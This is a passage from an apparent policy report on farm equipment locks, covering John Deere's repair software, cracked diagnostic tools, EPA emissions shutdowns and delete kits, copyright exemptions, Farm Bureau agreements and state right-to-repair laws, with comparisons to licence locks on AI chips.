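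That price difference makes it hard to use auctions to measure resistance to locks. Someone who buys a 1979 tractor for a tenth of the price may be annoyed with Deere, short of money, or both. Michigan Public's *Squeezed by a tough economy, many farmers are relying on decades-old machinery* (2026) attributes the recent interest in old equipment at least partly to a weak farm economy and historically high machinery prices. Dennis Kellogg, a sixth-generation Michigan farmer, keeps old machinery on his farm for parts.

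Mashange (2026), in *The U.S. Farm Machinery & Equipment Market*, found that sales of new machinery fell in 2025, along with sales of many kinds of used machinery. Mashange links the weak demand to low grain prices, lower farm incomes and expensive credit. If large numbers of farmers had been abandoning new tractors because of the software, sales of used ones should have been stronger. But the figures cover used machinery in general, so they could hide strong demand for the small share that predates electronics.

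Farmers who buy new tractors without electronics show more clearly what they want, because they are not simply looking for something second-hand. Ursa Ag, a company in Alberta, Canada, sells such a tractor for roughly half the price of a Deere. In 404 Media's *Demand Is Booming for New No Tech, Repairable Tractor* (2026), company representative Doug Wilson said that more than a thousand farmers from about 30 countries had contacted Ursa Ag after a farm show. One, in France, wrote by hand to ask for printed information because he did not own a computer. Wilson said he often heard from farmers who had bought machinery from 1987 to avoid having a computer on it.

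But Ursa Ag had built fewer than 100 tractors at that point and was trying to triple its capacity. Many of the enquiries may not become orders, and even a thousand sales would be tiny beside the number of Deere machines already on US farms. Some of the interest may again be due to the low price rather than a preference for simpler tractors. AgNavigator's *No tech, no problem* (2026) asks whether manufacturers have overestimated the demand for high-tech tractors, but Ursa Ag's sales are still much too small to show whether they have.

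At least for small farms, there were alternatives to manufacturers that restrict repairs before Ursa Ag, which 404 Media presents as the first real one. In *New report*, a message to a mailing list, Geer (2022) recommended the Branson, which had no electronics, and the even simpler Oggun, both small tractors assembled in the southern United States. Geer was fondest of two Fords from 1967 and 1974, which he said he could practically maintain with a wrench, a large screwdriver and a six-pound hammer.

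None of these machines would suit every job on a large farm. Wilson himself said a million-dollar Deere has technology "well worth the money", though he thought farms needed it for only about 5% of their work. A farmer could keep an expensive machine for that 5% and use simple ones for the rest. This would limit the damage from a software lock, but the locked machine may well be the combine, which the farmer cannot do without at harvest.

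Farmers can avoid software locks by using older tractors more easily than AI developers could avoid licences by using older chips. A tractor from 1979 can still pull a plough, and Folland could improve his with modern steering. AI chips become outdated much faster, so a stock of old unlicensed chips would let a frontier developer avoid a licence for only a few years. To avoid one for longer, buyers would need a manufacturer to keep making competitive chips that didn't require a licence.

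### How much circumvention achieved

There is no reliable count of the farmers who used cracked software, but it doesn't appear to have taken much work from dealers. In January 2025, 404 Media's *FTC Sues John Deere Over Its Repair Monopoly* covered a lawsuit in which the FTC argued that Deere still had monopoly power over repairs that required its software tool. Cracked copies had been circulating for at least eight years by then, and the FTC would have struggled to make that argument if they had taken much of this work from dealers.

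Many owners never needed cracked software. Craig Hickman, a New Zealand dairy farmer with a 15-year-old John Deere, told iTnews that he used his local dealer and that hacking the tractor hadn't come up. Others may have avoided it because of the legal doubts, or because they had never heard of the forums.

Cracked tools solved an immediate problem for the people who used them, and a nearby mechanic with a laptop could save a crop. But a cracked copy could do only what that version allowed, and a new tractor model might need files that nobody had leaked yet. Deere's 2026 settlement with the FTC is better in this respect because it also covers repair tools that Deere has not yet created, as 404 Media's *Farmers Finally Get a John Deere Right to Repair Agreement* explains.

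Circumvention probably did more as a political argument. While campaigning for a repair law in Nebraska, Kenney complained to Motherboard about technicians "running around" with cracked software. He argued that farmers would repair their tractors regardless, and that a law would let them do it openly. Boing Boing (2017) used Koebler's reporting in the same way, calling the black market an "ugly business" that legislation would end. Ordinary farmers buying pirated software from Ukraine also made a much better news story than the terms of a software licence.

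It's harder to show that the story changed any votes. Nebraska and seven other states were considering repair bills when Koebler's article came out, and by early 2021 lawmakers in at least 20 states had introduced one. But the campaign was also growing for other reasons, and Nebraska still had no repair law. Schrader reported that Gordon-Byrne was then talking about what would happen "if Nebraska does a bill for farm equipment".

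Both critics and supporters of Deere's locks could use the jailbreak as evidence. Kyle Wiens, iFixit's chief executive, said it showed that the food system depended on "outdated, unpatched" software, which undermined the idea that Deere's locks kept farmers safe. The Foundation for American Innovation's *How John Deere Hijacked Copyright Law to Keep You From Tinkering* cites hackers' work on tractors in its case against the company's use of copyright. But the fact that an outsider could take over a display also supports the case for stronger locks, and Sick Codes partly agreed. He wanted farmers to control their machines and manufacturers to take security more seriously, but these aims conflict whenever the security keeps farmers out.

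The jailbreak did not force Deere's first concession of 2022. In March, five months before Sick Codes gave his talk, Deere announced that it would sell its limited diagnostic tool directly to farmers, according to Modern Farmer's *John Deere to Sell Diagnostic Software Directly to Farmers* (2022). The change that mattered more to farmers came in July 2025, when Deere let customers reprogram controllers themselves. That was eight years after Koebler's article and almost three after the jailbreak, but only six months after the FTC sued.

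## Emissions shutdowns, a tractor lock that enforces a public rule

Deere chose to lock its repair software, but it built another lock, the emissions shutdown, into its tractors because the government expected it to. The shutdown cuts an engine's power when the pollution controls fail, run out of fluid or show signs of tampering. Regulators call this an inducement, and drivers usually call it a derate. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has to certify new engines before manufacturers can sell them in the United States, and it looked for such a shutdown before approving the exhaust treatment that many modern tractors use.

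The emissions shutdown is the tractor lock that most resembles a safety licence on AI chips, because it enforces a public rule and mostly benefits people who breathe the air but have no stake in the machine. The owner pays for the fluid and the repairs, and can avoid both by defeating the lock. Doing so is harder to defend than getting round a repair lock, because disabling the pollution controls makes other people's air worse. A farmer who gets round a repair lock to fit a new sensor harms nobody, except perhaps the dealer who loses the work.

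### Exhaust fluid and the sensors that check it

Diesel engines produce nitrogen oxides (NOx), gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog and fine particles. Selective catalytic reduction (SCR) removes most of them. An SCR system sprays diesel exhaust fluid, a mixture of urea and purified water, into the hot exhaust. The urea breaks down into ammonia, which reacts with the NOx on a catalyst to form nitrogen and water.

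SCR depends on the operator to keep refilling the fluid tank. EPA's *Nonroad SCR Certification* (2011), a presentation for manufacturers of engines for tractors, diggers and other off-road machines, called SCR unique among emission controls for this reason. The agency worried that operators would let the tank run dry or fill it with water, and thought some farmers might try to make their own fluid from agricultural urea and tap water.

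Sensors measure how much diesel exhaust fluid is in the tank, how concentrated it is, and how much NOx is left in the exhaust. The EPA listed nine kinds of tampering for manufacturers to consider, including a blocked fluid line and an unplugged pump, and suggested that an engine should detect tampering within an hour. But the controller may be unable to tell an unplugged sensor from a failed one, so a broken part can trigger the lock even when the owner hasn't tampered with anything.

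When the controller confirms a fault, it warns the driver and starts a timer. It then reduces torque, the engine's turning force, and may finally hold the engine at idle or refuse to restart it. Trucks usually end up with a speed limit instead. A speed limit would have little effect on a pump or a generator, which works while stationary, so the nonroad rules restrict the engine's power.

### From four hours to a hundred

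Under the 2011 approach, a nonroad engine was to shut down or drop to idle as soon as its fluid ran out. If the fluid was poor or someone had tampered with the system, the engine could run normally for four more hours. If poor fluid turned up again within 40 hours, the limit fell to 30 minutes. The EPA thought four hours was enough because mechanics can service nonroad machines where they stand. Four hours may have been enough for a pump with a blocked filter, but it was a poor assumption for any repair that needed a dealer's laptop.

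In August 2025, EPA's *Revised Guidance for Light Duty Vehicles, Heavy-Duty Diesel Engines and Nonroad Compression-Ignition* (2025) offered manufacturers a much slower schedule. The table compares it with the old limits as EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Guidance* (2025) summarises them.

| Type of machine | Old final step | New first step | New middle step | New final step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
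| Tractors and other nonroad machines | Idle only within 4 hours | 25% less torque after 36 hours | None | After 100 hours, 50% less torque, or idle only or no restart |
| Heavy trucks | 5 mph within 4 hours | 15% less torque after 10 hours or 650 miles | 30% less torque after 80 hours or 4,200 miles | 25 mph after 160 hours or 8,400 miles |
| Heavy pickups and light diesel vehicles | 5 mph within 4 hours | None | None | 45 mph after 80 hours or 4,200 miles |

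If the timer counts running hours, a combine that works 12 hours a day now has three days before it loses any power and just over eight before the final step. The driver of a nonroad machine can also restore full power up to three times per incident, for 30 minutes each time. This gives time to move the machine somewhere safe or to let the system check whether the fault is gone.

The EPA's guidance still allows manufacturers to choose idle-only operation or no restart at 100 hours. The agency's fact sheet makes the change sound more generous by giving a 50% loss of torque as the final step for nonroad machines. Manufacturers can also keep their old schedules, because the guidance is not binding. A farmer gets the extra time only if the manufacturer writes new software and someone installs it. The EPA (2026) says manufacturers have made such software available for more than a million engines,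 but it doesn't separate tractors from trucks or say how many owners have installed it.

### The market in delete kits

Some owners remove the pollution controls altogether, which mechanics call a "delete". It usually starts with altered engine software, because the original software would detect the missing parts and shut the engine down. The mechanic can then remove or block the hardware.

The best estimate of how common deletes are covers road vehicles. The EPA (2021) estimated from about five years of civil investigations that people had removed the emissions controls from more than 550,000 diesel pickups in a decade, about 15% of the pickups in that class originally fitted with them. Over their lifetimes, these pickups would emit more than 570,000 tons of excess NOx and 5,000 tons of soot and other particles. Green Car Reports' *Illegal emissions tampering on diesel trucks is rampant*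 quotes the agency's comparison of this excess pollution to adding more than nine million unmodified pickups to the roads, or about 16 for every deleted one.

These figures don't include tractors. The agency drew them from cases it had investigated, so they may also undercount pickups. MotorBiscuit's *EPA is coming for diesel pickup owners defeating emissions devices* quotes a report that lists agricultural equipment among the machines people modify, but gives no number for it. Farm deletes seem possible, given the file-editing tools sold on the tractor forums. But applying the 15% figure to tractors would be a guess, since farmers and pickup owners use their machines differently and modify them for different reasons.

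Owners who delete their emissions controls are probably more often avoiding breakdowns and repair bills, or looking for extra power, than saving money on diesel exhaust fluid. The Natural Resources Defense Council's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), filed with seven other environmental groups, puts the fluid's price at $3.50 a gallon and says a gallon treats about 50 gallons of diesel. A farm that burned 10,000 gallons of diesel a year would therefore save only about $700 by using no fluid, and one lost day at harvest could easily cost more than that.

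The shutdown appears to deter simpler kinds of cheating, such as putting water in the tank, which soon leads to a loss of power. According to *Comments of the California Air Resources Board* (2026), tampering with trucks in California fell dramatically after manufacturers introduced power cuts for SCR faults. This is compatible with the EPA's estimate of 550,000 deleted pickups, because a driver who pays for a full delete gets rid of the shutdown along with the pollution controls.

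### Fines, prosecutions and a pardon

The Clean Air Act forbids anyone to knowingly disable a vehicle's emissions controls or to sell what regulators call defeat devices, parts mainly intended to bypass those controls. According to Fleet Maintenance's *DOJ won’t pursue jail time for diesel deleting* (2026), civil penalties can reach $45,268 for each tampered engine and $4,527 for each device or act of tampering.

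President Trump's first administration made tampering with emissions controls a national enforcement priority, and most of the enforcement took place under President Biden, according to the law firm Van Ness Feldman's *EPA Proposes to Revise Biden-era Heavy Duty Truck Rules* (2026). Some cases were criminal. Troy Lake, a diesel mechanic, spent months in prison for disabling the controls on commercial trucks. Trump later pardoned him, according to Cowboy State Daily's *Department Of Justice Halts Federal Diesel 'Delete' Prosecutions* (2026).

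In 2025 the second Trump administration loosened the shutdown but did not change the formal policy on prosecution. On 21 January 2026, Deputy Attorney General Todd Blanche told federal prosecutors to bring no more criminal charges over defeat devices and to drop the pending cases. CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating* called this the Justice Department's first formal step to scale back environmental prosecutions since Trump's return to office. Some companies that had already been sentenced also benefited. In March a court ended the probation of Rudy's Performance Parts early and cancelled its unpaid criminal fines, according to Sidley (2026), the law firm that defended it.

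The effect on tractors is less clear. The department's statement, quoted in Heavy Duty Trucking, refers to tampering with diagnostic devices "in motor vehicles". The Clean Air Act uses that term for vehicles designed for streets and highways, so a strict reading of the statement would not cover farm machines. Prosecutors who have given up on truck cases may not want to bring tractor cases either, but the statement doesn't rule them out.

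Civil fines remain possible, though the administration has softened its position on those too. In June 2026 a presidential memorandum told the EPA to consider giving lower priority to civil cases against people who try in good faith to restore their own vehicles to original condition. This protects owners who make mistakes during repairs, but not those who buy delete kits. States can also still act against tampering with vehicles already in use, and Van Ness Feldman expects California and others to consider more inspections and roadside monitoring.

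### False alarms and the dispute over who may reset an engine

The shutdown became a repair grievance because it often stopped engines that had plenty of good fluid. EPA's *Diesel Exhaust Fluid (DEF) Sensor Guidance Letter* (2026) acknowledges that a failed sensor can trigger a shutdown when there is no emissions problem. A sensor error in 2021 affected every vehicle and engine brand and led to an industry-wide recall. Fluid-quality sensors have among the highest failure rates of any SCR part, according to EPA findings that CARB cites. EPA had also noticed that manufacturers set engines to shut down for far more kinds of fault than the rule required.

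A false alarm is particularly damaging on a farm because crops must be harvested on time. The EPA says it has heard from people who lost harvests. A lock can also be stricter than the regulator intended. In the earlier case of Kevin Anderson, the tractor would not start after his nephew refilled the empty tank. The EPA had said in 2011 that a tractor shut down for an empty tank should be able to restart after a refill. If the empty tank was the only fault, the lock on Anderson's tractor was stricter than the agency had asked for.

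Even after a successful repair, an engine could stay stuck at idle. *Deere & Company's Request for Review and Guidance*, the company's June 2025 letter to the EPA, explains that some faults clear only after the exhaust gets hot enough for the system to check itself, and an engine held at idle may never get that hot. Deere described such an engine as "bricked". Someone then had to reset the shutdown with a software tool that only dealers had.

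Deere blamed the EPA for that restriction and quoted some strong evidence in its letter. In 2010 the EPA and CARB told manufacturers that using generic scan tools to clear a shutdown was "not acceptable". In 2014 the EPA wrote that, at the final step, a machine should be unable to do its work until "service intervention becomes absolutely necessary". Deere asked for permission to give customers and independent repairers the reset function, and asked for an answer within a month.

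The EPA took almost eight months to answer the general question. Its *Clarification Regarding the Practice of Temporarily Disabling Aspects of an Emission Control* (2026), dated 30 January, says that the Clean Air Act allows people to disable emissions controls temporarily for a repair, provided that the controls work properly afterwards. It adds that the law doesn't limit this to tools unavailable to the public. The override should end automatically once the repair is done, and the engine should return to its restricted state if the fault is still there. In its 2 February announcement, the EPA (2026) presented the guidance as an advance for farmers' right to repair.

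The EPA said it was only reaffirming existing policy and that some manufacturers had misread the law. That is hard to reconcile with its earlier guidance. The statute had long contained an exception for repairs, but a manufacturer that read the 2010 and 2014 documents had good reason to keep the reset tool away from customers. Deere's clean-air argument for restricting this one function was therefore more than a pretext. The argument does not justify the wider repair lock, because most of the reprogramming that Deere reserved for dealers had nothing to do with resetting an emissions shutdown.

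Associated Equipment Distributors, which represents machinery dealers, said its initial reading was that the guidance did not "change current practice or law", according to Farm Equipment's *EPA Issues Guidance on Self Repair of Nonroad Engines* (2026). Like the August 2025 schedule, the guidance is not binding. It removed an excuse for withholding the tool but did not require any company to supply it, which is why the override that Deere must now provide under its 2026 settlement matters.

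The EPA's letter *DEF Quality Monitoring Using Alternate Sensor Technologies* (March 2026) allows manufacturers to check the fluid with NOx sensors in the exhaust instead of the failure-prone quality sensor. Manufacturers can also update existing engines to do so without committing illegal tampering. In 2011 the agency had preferred the quality sensor because it detected smaller changes in the fluid and detected them faster. The EPA now accepts a slower and less precise check in return for fewer false alarms.

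The official estimates of savings from this change need caution. The Small Business Administration (SBA), a US government agency, puts them at $13.79 billion a year. The EPA's fact sheet gives the farm share as "$4.39", but the other figures add up only if this means $4.39 billion. That would be slightly more than U.S. PIRG's estimate of what all repair restrictions cost American farmers, and about six times the $727 million a year that the SBA expected family farms to save from the slower shutdown schedule. One type of sensor, though troublesome, is unlikely to cost farmers more than all repair restrictions combined.

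### Whether an alarm would be enough

The case for the shutdown rests on the health effects of NOx. Breathing nitrogen dioxide, one of the NOx gases, can quickly trigger an asthma attack. NOx also reacts in the air to form ozone, which inflames the airways, and fine particles, which scientists have linked to heart disease and early death. CARB says that using water instead of exhaust fluid could raise a truck's NOx emissions about a hundredfold. The EPA's figures for pickups work out to a smaller multiple, probably because those pickups had to meet looser standards. At either ratio, a few owners who cheat can cancel out the emissions cuts of many who comply.

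NRDC and its partners estimate that if just 2% of heavy road vehicles ran without the fluid, the extra pollution would cause between 16,200 and 37,300 premature deaths in the United States from 2027 to 2055. For off-road machines, CARB calculated about 2,300 extra deaths in California alone by 2050. That total includes construction and industrial equipment as well as tractors, and it assumes that 20% of SCR systems would be tampered with if the power cuts disappeared. At 2%, the same calculation would give roughly 230 deaths, which is still a serious harm but would make the argument for the power cuts much less one-sided.

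These groups were responding to a proposal the EPA announced on 9 July 2026. According to EPA's *Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), new engines, including those in farm machines, would no longer lose power when their exhaust-fluid systems failed, and drivers would get warning lights or sounds instead. The agency also asked whether to let manufacturers make the same change to machines already in use. Van Ness Feldman says that the existing power cuts could continue through model year 2028 and that manufacturers could still cut power to protect the engine.

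Critics doubt that a warning would change much. The Environmental Protection Network's *EPN Comments on Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026) argues that a warning would make NOx control "effectively voluntary". CARB says roadside inspectors have already found trucks with tape over the warning light. It also says that an alarm is useless on a pump or generator with nobody nearby, and that a driver might put up with a 90-second sound every hour.

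The EPA says its proposal, which also changes warranties and other truck rules, would keep almost 90% of the NOx reductions expected from the truck standards it adopted in 2023. But CARB notes that the agency never estimated how much pollution would result from ending the power cuts. The 90% figure therefore seems to assume that drivers will keep using the fluid once there is no penalty for not using it.

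CARB also calls the stories of lost harvests anecdotal and wants a scientific survey. It notes that the EPA offered no evidence of complaints from construction firms, which use similar engines. Timing may partly explain this, since a builder who loses two days can often make them up later, while a farmer with ripe grain may not be able to. CARB has a stronger case when it asks for data. In February 2026 the EPA demanded failure records from 14 manufacturers, which make more than 80% of the products that use SCR, and it has since received them. CARB could not find the results in the public file. Until the EPA releases them, outsiders cannot tell what share of shutdowns were false alarms.

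The two sides are closer on tractors than their language suggests. CARB agrees that manufacturers should fix unreliable sensors, and it has not asked the EPA to restore the four-hour limit. It wants the EPA to write the August 2025 schedule into regulation, which would give a farmer up to 100 hours to deal with a fault, though an unrepaired tractor would still eventually lose power. As of mid-November 2026, the EPA had not issued a final rule, according to *What fleets need to know about EPA's proposed 2027 NOx rule changes* (Clark, 2026).

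## Copyright exemptions, voluntary agreements and state repair laws

Pollution rules explain only one of the tractor's locks. The repair lock benefited from copyright law, which makes it illegal for even a machine's owner to bypass many software locks.

### The two bans in section 1201

Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act in 1998, when film and music companies feared mass copying over the internet. Its section 1201 bans most attempts to get around a technical lock on a copyrighted work, as the U.S. Copyright Office's *Exemption to Prohibition on Circumvention of Copyright Protection Systems for Access Control* (2024) explains. Copyright covers computer programs, including the firmware in a tractor, so farmers who break the lock on a controller can be liable even if they never share a copy of the program.

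The anti-trafficking provisions of section 1201 separately forbid people to make, import or supply tools or services designed mainly for circumvention. A copyright owner can claim $200 to $2,500 for each unlawful act or device. Someone who breaks this ban, or the ban on circumvention itself, wilfully and for profit risks up to five years in prison for a first offence.

The act has some permanent exemptions, including one for security testing. For other uses, people can ask for a temporary exemption through a process the Copyright Office runs every three years. The Register of Copyrights, who heads the office, makes recommendations, and the Librarian of Congress decides. A temporary exemption lapses after three years unless the Librarian renews it.

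### The farm vehicle exemption since 2015

In the round that ended in 2015, the digital-rights group Electronic Frontier Foundation and others asked for an exemption for repairs to cars and farm machines. Deere opposed it, arguing that a farmer owned the tractor but not the copy of the software inside it, and had only an implied licence, or unwritten permission, to run that software. US copyright law lets the owner of a copy of a program adapt it when that is an essential step in using it with a machine. If Deere was correct, farmers could not rely on that right.

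The argument had some basis, because software companies often license copies instead of selling them. But Deere did not issue its written licence until the following year, and the Librarian granted the exemption in October 2015 anyway. The Copyright Office did not have to settle who owned the copy, because altering software for a repair could also be fair use, which needs no permission from the copyright owner.

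The first version of the exemption required owners to do the work themselves and excluded entertainment systems and telematics, the systems that transmit a machine's data. Owners also had to wait a year before starting, which gave the EPA and other agencies time to prepare. The exemption did not protect anyone who broke another law in the process, so it never covered deleting pollution controls.

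In 2018 the Librarian of Congress dropped the rule that only the owner could do the work and extended the exemption to telematics systems. The 2021 round extended it to boats. In 2024 the Librarian added a new exemption for reading, storing and sharing a vehicle's operational data. This includes diagnostic data from agricultural vehicles, according to Mondaq's *Final Rule Issued in the US Copyright Office's Ninth Triennial Section 1201*. The next round is due in 2027.

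Exemptions can be very narrow. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 1201 Rulemaking* (2024) considered a proposal to cover repairs to commercial industrial equipment, but the resulting exemption covers only machines that prepare food in shops and restaurants, such as ice-cream machines. The owner of an AI chip would probably need a new exemption to bypass a licence check, and would have trouble describing the bypass as a repair.

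### Permission to break a lock without the tools to do it

Farmers gained less from the exemptions than the wording suggests, because the Librarian can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on circumvention but not from the ban on supplying tools for it. A farmer may legally break the lock on a tractor to repair it, but a company that sells the farmer a program to break the lock may be violating federal law. Very few farmers could write such a program themselves, since even Sick Codes, a security researcher, needed months to take over a tractor display.

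Hired mechanics are in an uncertain legal position. Since 2018 the exemption has allowed people other than the owner to do the work, but a mechanic who breaks locks for paying customers could be supplying a circumvention service. The NTIA, the Commerce Department agency that the Copyright Office consults about exemptions, complained in 2024 that it was unclear what help third parties could give. It also complained that exemptions were often too narrow and that the law didn't make clear what counts as a lock.

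This legal risk falls mainly on businesses with something to lose. Deere could easily find and sue a company like Bosch, while an anonymous seller on a members-only forum had much less to worry about. Section 1201 probably discouraged toolmakers from developing a rival to Deere's repair program. The ban might also help protect a licence lock on AI chips by keeping bypass tools off the open market in the United States, if courts agreed that the licence check protected copyrighted firmware. It would do little to stop a government laboratory abroad from bypassing the lock.

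Campaigners therefore wanted manufacturers to hand over their own tools, since a farmer with the dealer's program doesn't need to break the lock. The FARM Act, a bill introduced in Congress in October 2025, would change both parts of the law. The *FARM Act One Pager* (2025) from Senator Welch's office says that owners could repair and upgrade machines without violating copyright law, manufacturers would have to supply the firmware and tools, and the FTC would enforce this.

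### The Farm Bureau's deal with Deere

Manufacturers preferred to make such promises voluntarily. On 8 January 2023, after two years of negotiations, Deere signed a memorandum of understanding with the American Farm Bureau Federation, the largest US farm organisation. As Harrington reports in *American Farm Bureau and John Deere Sign Memorandum of Understanding*, Deere promised farmers and independent repairers timely access to the manuals, tools and software needed to operate, maintain, repair or upgrade its machines. It could charge for this on "fair and reasonable" terms, which the memorandum defined as "equitable terms for access". It could also withhold trade secrets, and did not have to help anyone change an engine's power or override safety features or emissions controls.

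Agri-Pulse's *John Deere Farm Bureau MOU fills some gaps but leaves others* (2023) reports that most of what the memorandum covered was already Deere's policy. Collis Jones, a Deere vice president, said the aim was to formalise what the company already offered. Walter Schweitzer, president of the Montana Farmers Union, wanted to know whether the memorandum covered the repair lock. He said "they've really done a good job of defining my ability to diagnose," but he could find no clear promise of the means to pair a new sensor with the onboard computer.

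A similar agreement with CNH Industrial, which makes Case IH and New Holland machines, shows why he was unsure. In the American Farm Bureau Federation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023), CNH promises updates to embedded software for repairs, and the definition of "code" includes information needed to activate a part. But the memorandum defines the software on offer as CNH's existing service tool, and the functions it lists are looking up fault codes, connecting to a machine and calibrating it, not loading firmware onto a new controller. CNH also agreed not to stop farmers from legally getting tools from third parties, while keeping its right to sue for copyright infringement. That concession was worth little because of the ban on supplying circumvention tools.

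In return for Deere's promises, the Farm Bureau agreed to encourage its state organisations not to introduce, promote or support repair laws that went further than the memorandum. Its lawyer, Andy Friedman, told Agri-Pulse that the state Farm Bureaus were still free to do as they liked, but Julie Keown-Bomar of the Wisconsin Farmers Union told Wisconsin Public Radio that the clause was "a bit of a gag order". Even encouragement probably had some effect, because a legislator who hears that the biggest farm group is satisfied has an easy reason to vote no.

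A farmer who thinks a dealer has broken the memorandum can discuss it with the dealer, and then with Deere. The Farm Bureau can join if the dispute is over the meaning of a core provision. The procedure ends there, with no arbitrator and no penalty. Harrington thought a court was unlikely to enforce the document. Brook Duer, a lawyer at Penn State's agricultural law centre, thought a court might well treat it as a contract, but noted that either side could leave on 15 days' notice and owe nothing afterwards. Duer said the deal had "relationship teeth", meaning that a rash withdrawal would damage relations between Deere and the Farm Bureau.

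Deere's voluntary agreement lets either side withdraw on 15 days' notice if a state or the federal government adopts a repair law or regulation. Legislators who voted for a repair law therefore risked giving Deere a reason to cancel it. Colorado passed a repair law within four months of the agreement, but neither side appears to have withdrawn.

Deere's competitors soon signed similar agreements. CNH followed in March 2023, then AGCO and Kubota, and CLAAS in June. Western Kansas News' *New Right to Repair MOUs Bring Industry Coverage to 70%* reports that the agreements with the first four manufacturers, including Deere, covered 70% of US farm machinery sales.

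Farmers had some reason to doubt these promises. In 2018 a dealers' association in the western states had made an agreement with the California Farm Bureau, but Willie Cade, a repair advocate, told Vermont legislators that the dealers never kept it. Cade (2023), in *Right to Repair Legal Review*, also says this failure made the Deere memorandum necessary. The National Farmers Union (2023) called the new memorandum non-binding and full of potential loopholes. A month after the signing, O'Reilly and other advocates compared the customer and dealer versions of Deere's repair program and found that the customer version still lacked functions that dealers had. Senator Elizabeth Warren later wrote to Deere about the memorandum, citing a 2024 newspaper report that farmers were having problems with it.

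A voluntary agreement worked better for cars. Faegre Drinker's *Unlocking the Right to Repair* (2026) says the car industry's 2014 memorandum became a de facto national standard. The car makers modelled it on a law that Massachusetts had already passed, and they could expect more laws if they broke the agreement. Deere signed its agreement with the Farm Bureau before any state had a repair law for farm equipment, and the Farm Bureau agreed in return to discourage such laws.

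### Colorado's law

Governor Jared Polis signed Colorado's farm repair act on 25 April 2023, and it took effect on 1 January 2024. The bill had passed the Senate's agriculture committee by only 4 votes to 3. The final votes were 44 to 16 in the House and 23 to 10 in the Senate, according to the Colorado General Assembly's *Consumer Right To Repair Agricultural Equipment* (2023).

The Colorado General Assembly's *House Bill 23-1011* (2023) requires manufacturers to supply owners and independent repairers with parts, firmware, tools and manuals on fair and reasonable terms. They must also supply whatever is needed to reset a security lock that a repair has tripped, but can do this through "secure release systems", which would let them check who is asking. Contract terms that would limit these duties are void if the manufacturer agreed to them after 1 January 2023.

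One clause deals directly with the repair lock by treating terms as unfair if they require a part or its firmware to be "registered or paired with or approved by the manufacturer" before it works. It is less clear whether this rules out Deere's current system, in which anyone can buy access but a new controller still needs a file from Deere. Deere could argue that the file is just the firmware the part needs to run. A farmer could answer that needing an account and a paid licence amounts to needing approval. No court seems to have decided the point.

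The act's exceptions are narrower than those in the memorandum. A manufacturer can keep trade secrets, but can't refuse to supply a tool by claiming that the tool is a trade secret. Repairers may not disable safety warnings or put a machine in breach of emissions law, except as necessary for the repair. The act also protects manufacturers and dealers from liability for other people's bad repairs, and doesn't cover irrigation equipment or crop-spraying aircraft.

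Foley & Lardner (2023), a law firm, read Colorado's bill as exempting manufacturers that had signed a national memorandum, so long as the memorandum gave farmers everything in the act. The final text leaves little of that exemption, because the memorandum nominally governs but owners keep any right that it would deny them. The act's repeal clause is a greater threat to it. The clause ends the act if Congress creates a right to repair farm equipment, even if that right is weaker, which could leave the state's farmers worse off.

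A manufacturer that violates the act commits a deceptive trade practice under Colorado's general consumer protection law. The attorney general can then seek penalties, and customers can sue for damages. A farmer with a complaint against Deere can therefore go to court in Colorado, whereas under the memorandum the farmer could only ask for another meeting.

No one has measured the act's effect well. When the FTC sued Deere a year after the act took effect, it alleged that Deere still made its full repair tool available only to dealers (Investigate Midwest, 2025). Deere did not let customers reprogram controllers until July 2025, and then offered the service well beyond Colorado. The act may have added to the pressure on Deere, but the timing fits the federal lawsuit better. The 2026 settlements give farmers in every state much of what Colorado required, so the act's effect will be even harder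 to isolate from now on.

### Bills in other states and in Congress

Colorado is still the only state with a repair law for farm equipment. Faegre Drinker counted 13 states with repair laws of some kind in July 2026. Of these, California, Minnesota and Washington exempt farm machinery, as does Texas, according to iFixit's *Texas Is Fixin’ to Fix Repair*. Kansas excludes heavy equipment. Oregon and Washington forbid electronics makers from using software to block replacement parts, but neither ban covers tractors.

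State legislators have tried repeatedly to pass repair laws. Reuters' *Colorado’s ag equipment right-to-repair bill signed into law* (2023) counted bills in 16 states that year. By 2025, every state had considered a repair bill for some type of product, according to 24x7 (2025), which listed new farm repair bills in Wisconsin and West Virginia. A Michigan farm repair bill died in committee in 2024. In early 2026, iFixit's *Iowa Farmers Are Leading the Fight for Repair* counted 55 repair bills of all kinds in 20 states.

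Iowa came closest in 2026, even though Deere has some of its biggest factories there. In April its House passed a bill that would require manufacturers to supply parts, software and tools free or at a fair cost, and give farmers ownership of their machines' data, according to Iowa Public Radio's *‘Right to repair’ farm equipment bill passes Iowa House* (2026). Its sponsor, Republican Derek Wulf, complained that farmers now needed "a password and a corporate blessing to turn a wrench", Vinton Today reported. The House also passed a narrower bill on diesel exhaust fluid systems. The Senate did not advance the broader bill, according to a Farmers Union article listed in Ground News' *Legislature Adjourns With Work Left Undone*.

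In Congress, the FARM Act has a rival, the Farm Freedom to Repair Act, which Representative Victoria Spartz introduced in March 2026. Neither had become law by the end of July. The Deere settlements could make further laws harder to pass, since opponents can now say that farmers already have the tools. But the settlements bind only Deere and only for ten years.

### The manufacturers' case and the replies

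Safety is the easiest argument for manufacturers to explain to a legislator. A combine can kill someone, and an amateur who changes its software might disable a protection that the operator relies on. Repair supporters answer that loading the manufacturer's own file onto a new controller restores the machine to its original design. Farmers already repair brakes and hydraulics without asking anyone. In *Nixing the Fix*, a 2021 report to Congress, the FTC acknowledged manufacturers' intellectual property rights but found many of their other reasons for restricting repair less persuasive, as Faegre Drinker notes. Manufacturers would have a much better case if they had evidence that independently repaired machines injure more people.

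The manufacturers' worry about pollution is better founded, because some owners do remove emissions controls. The usual reply is that a repair tool loads approved files and can't edit them, and that Colorado's act and federal law both still forbid tampering. This is mostly right, though Colorado's exception for whatever a repair requires leaves some room for abuse. Some supporters of repair laws also make the manufacturers' suspicions look reasonable. Wulf called exhaust fluid systems "costly and burdensome" (News From The States, *Farmers could repair diesel exhaust fluid systems under House passed bill*). Spartz introduced her repair bill on the same day as another bill that would exempt off-road farm equipment from emissions rules (Rep. Spartz's office, *Spartz Introduces Bills to Reduce Costs for Farmers and Consumers*, 2026).

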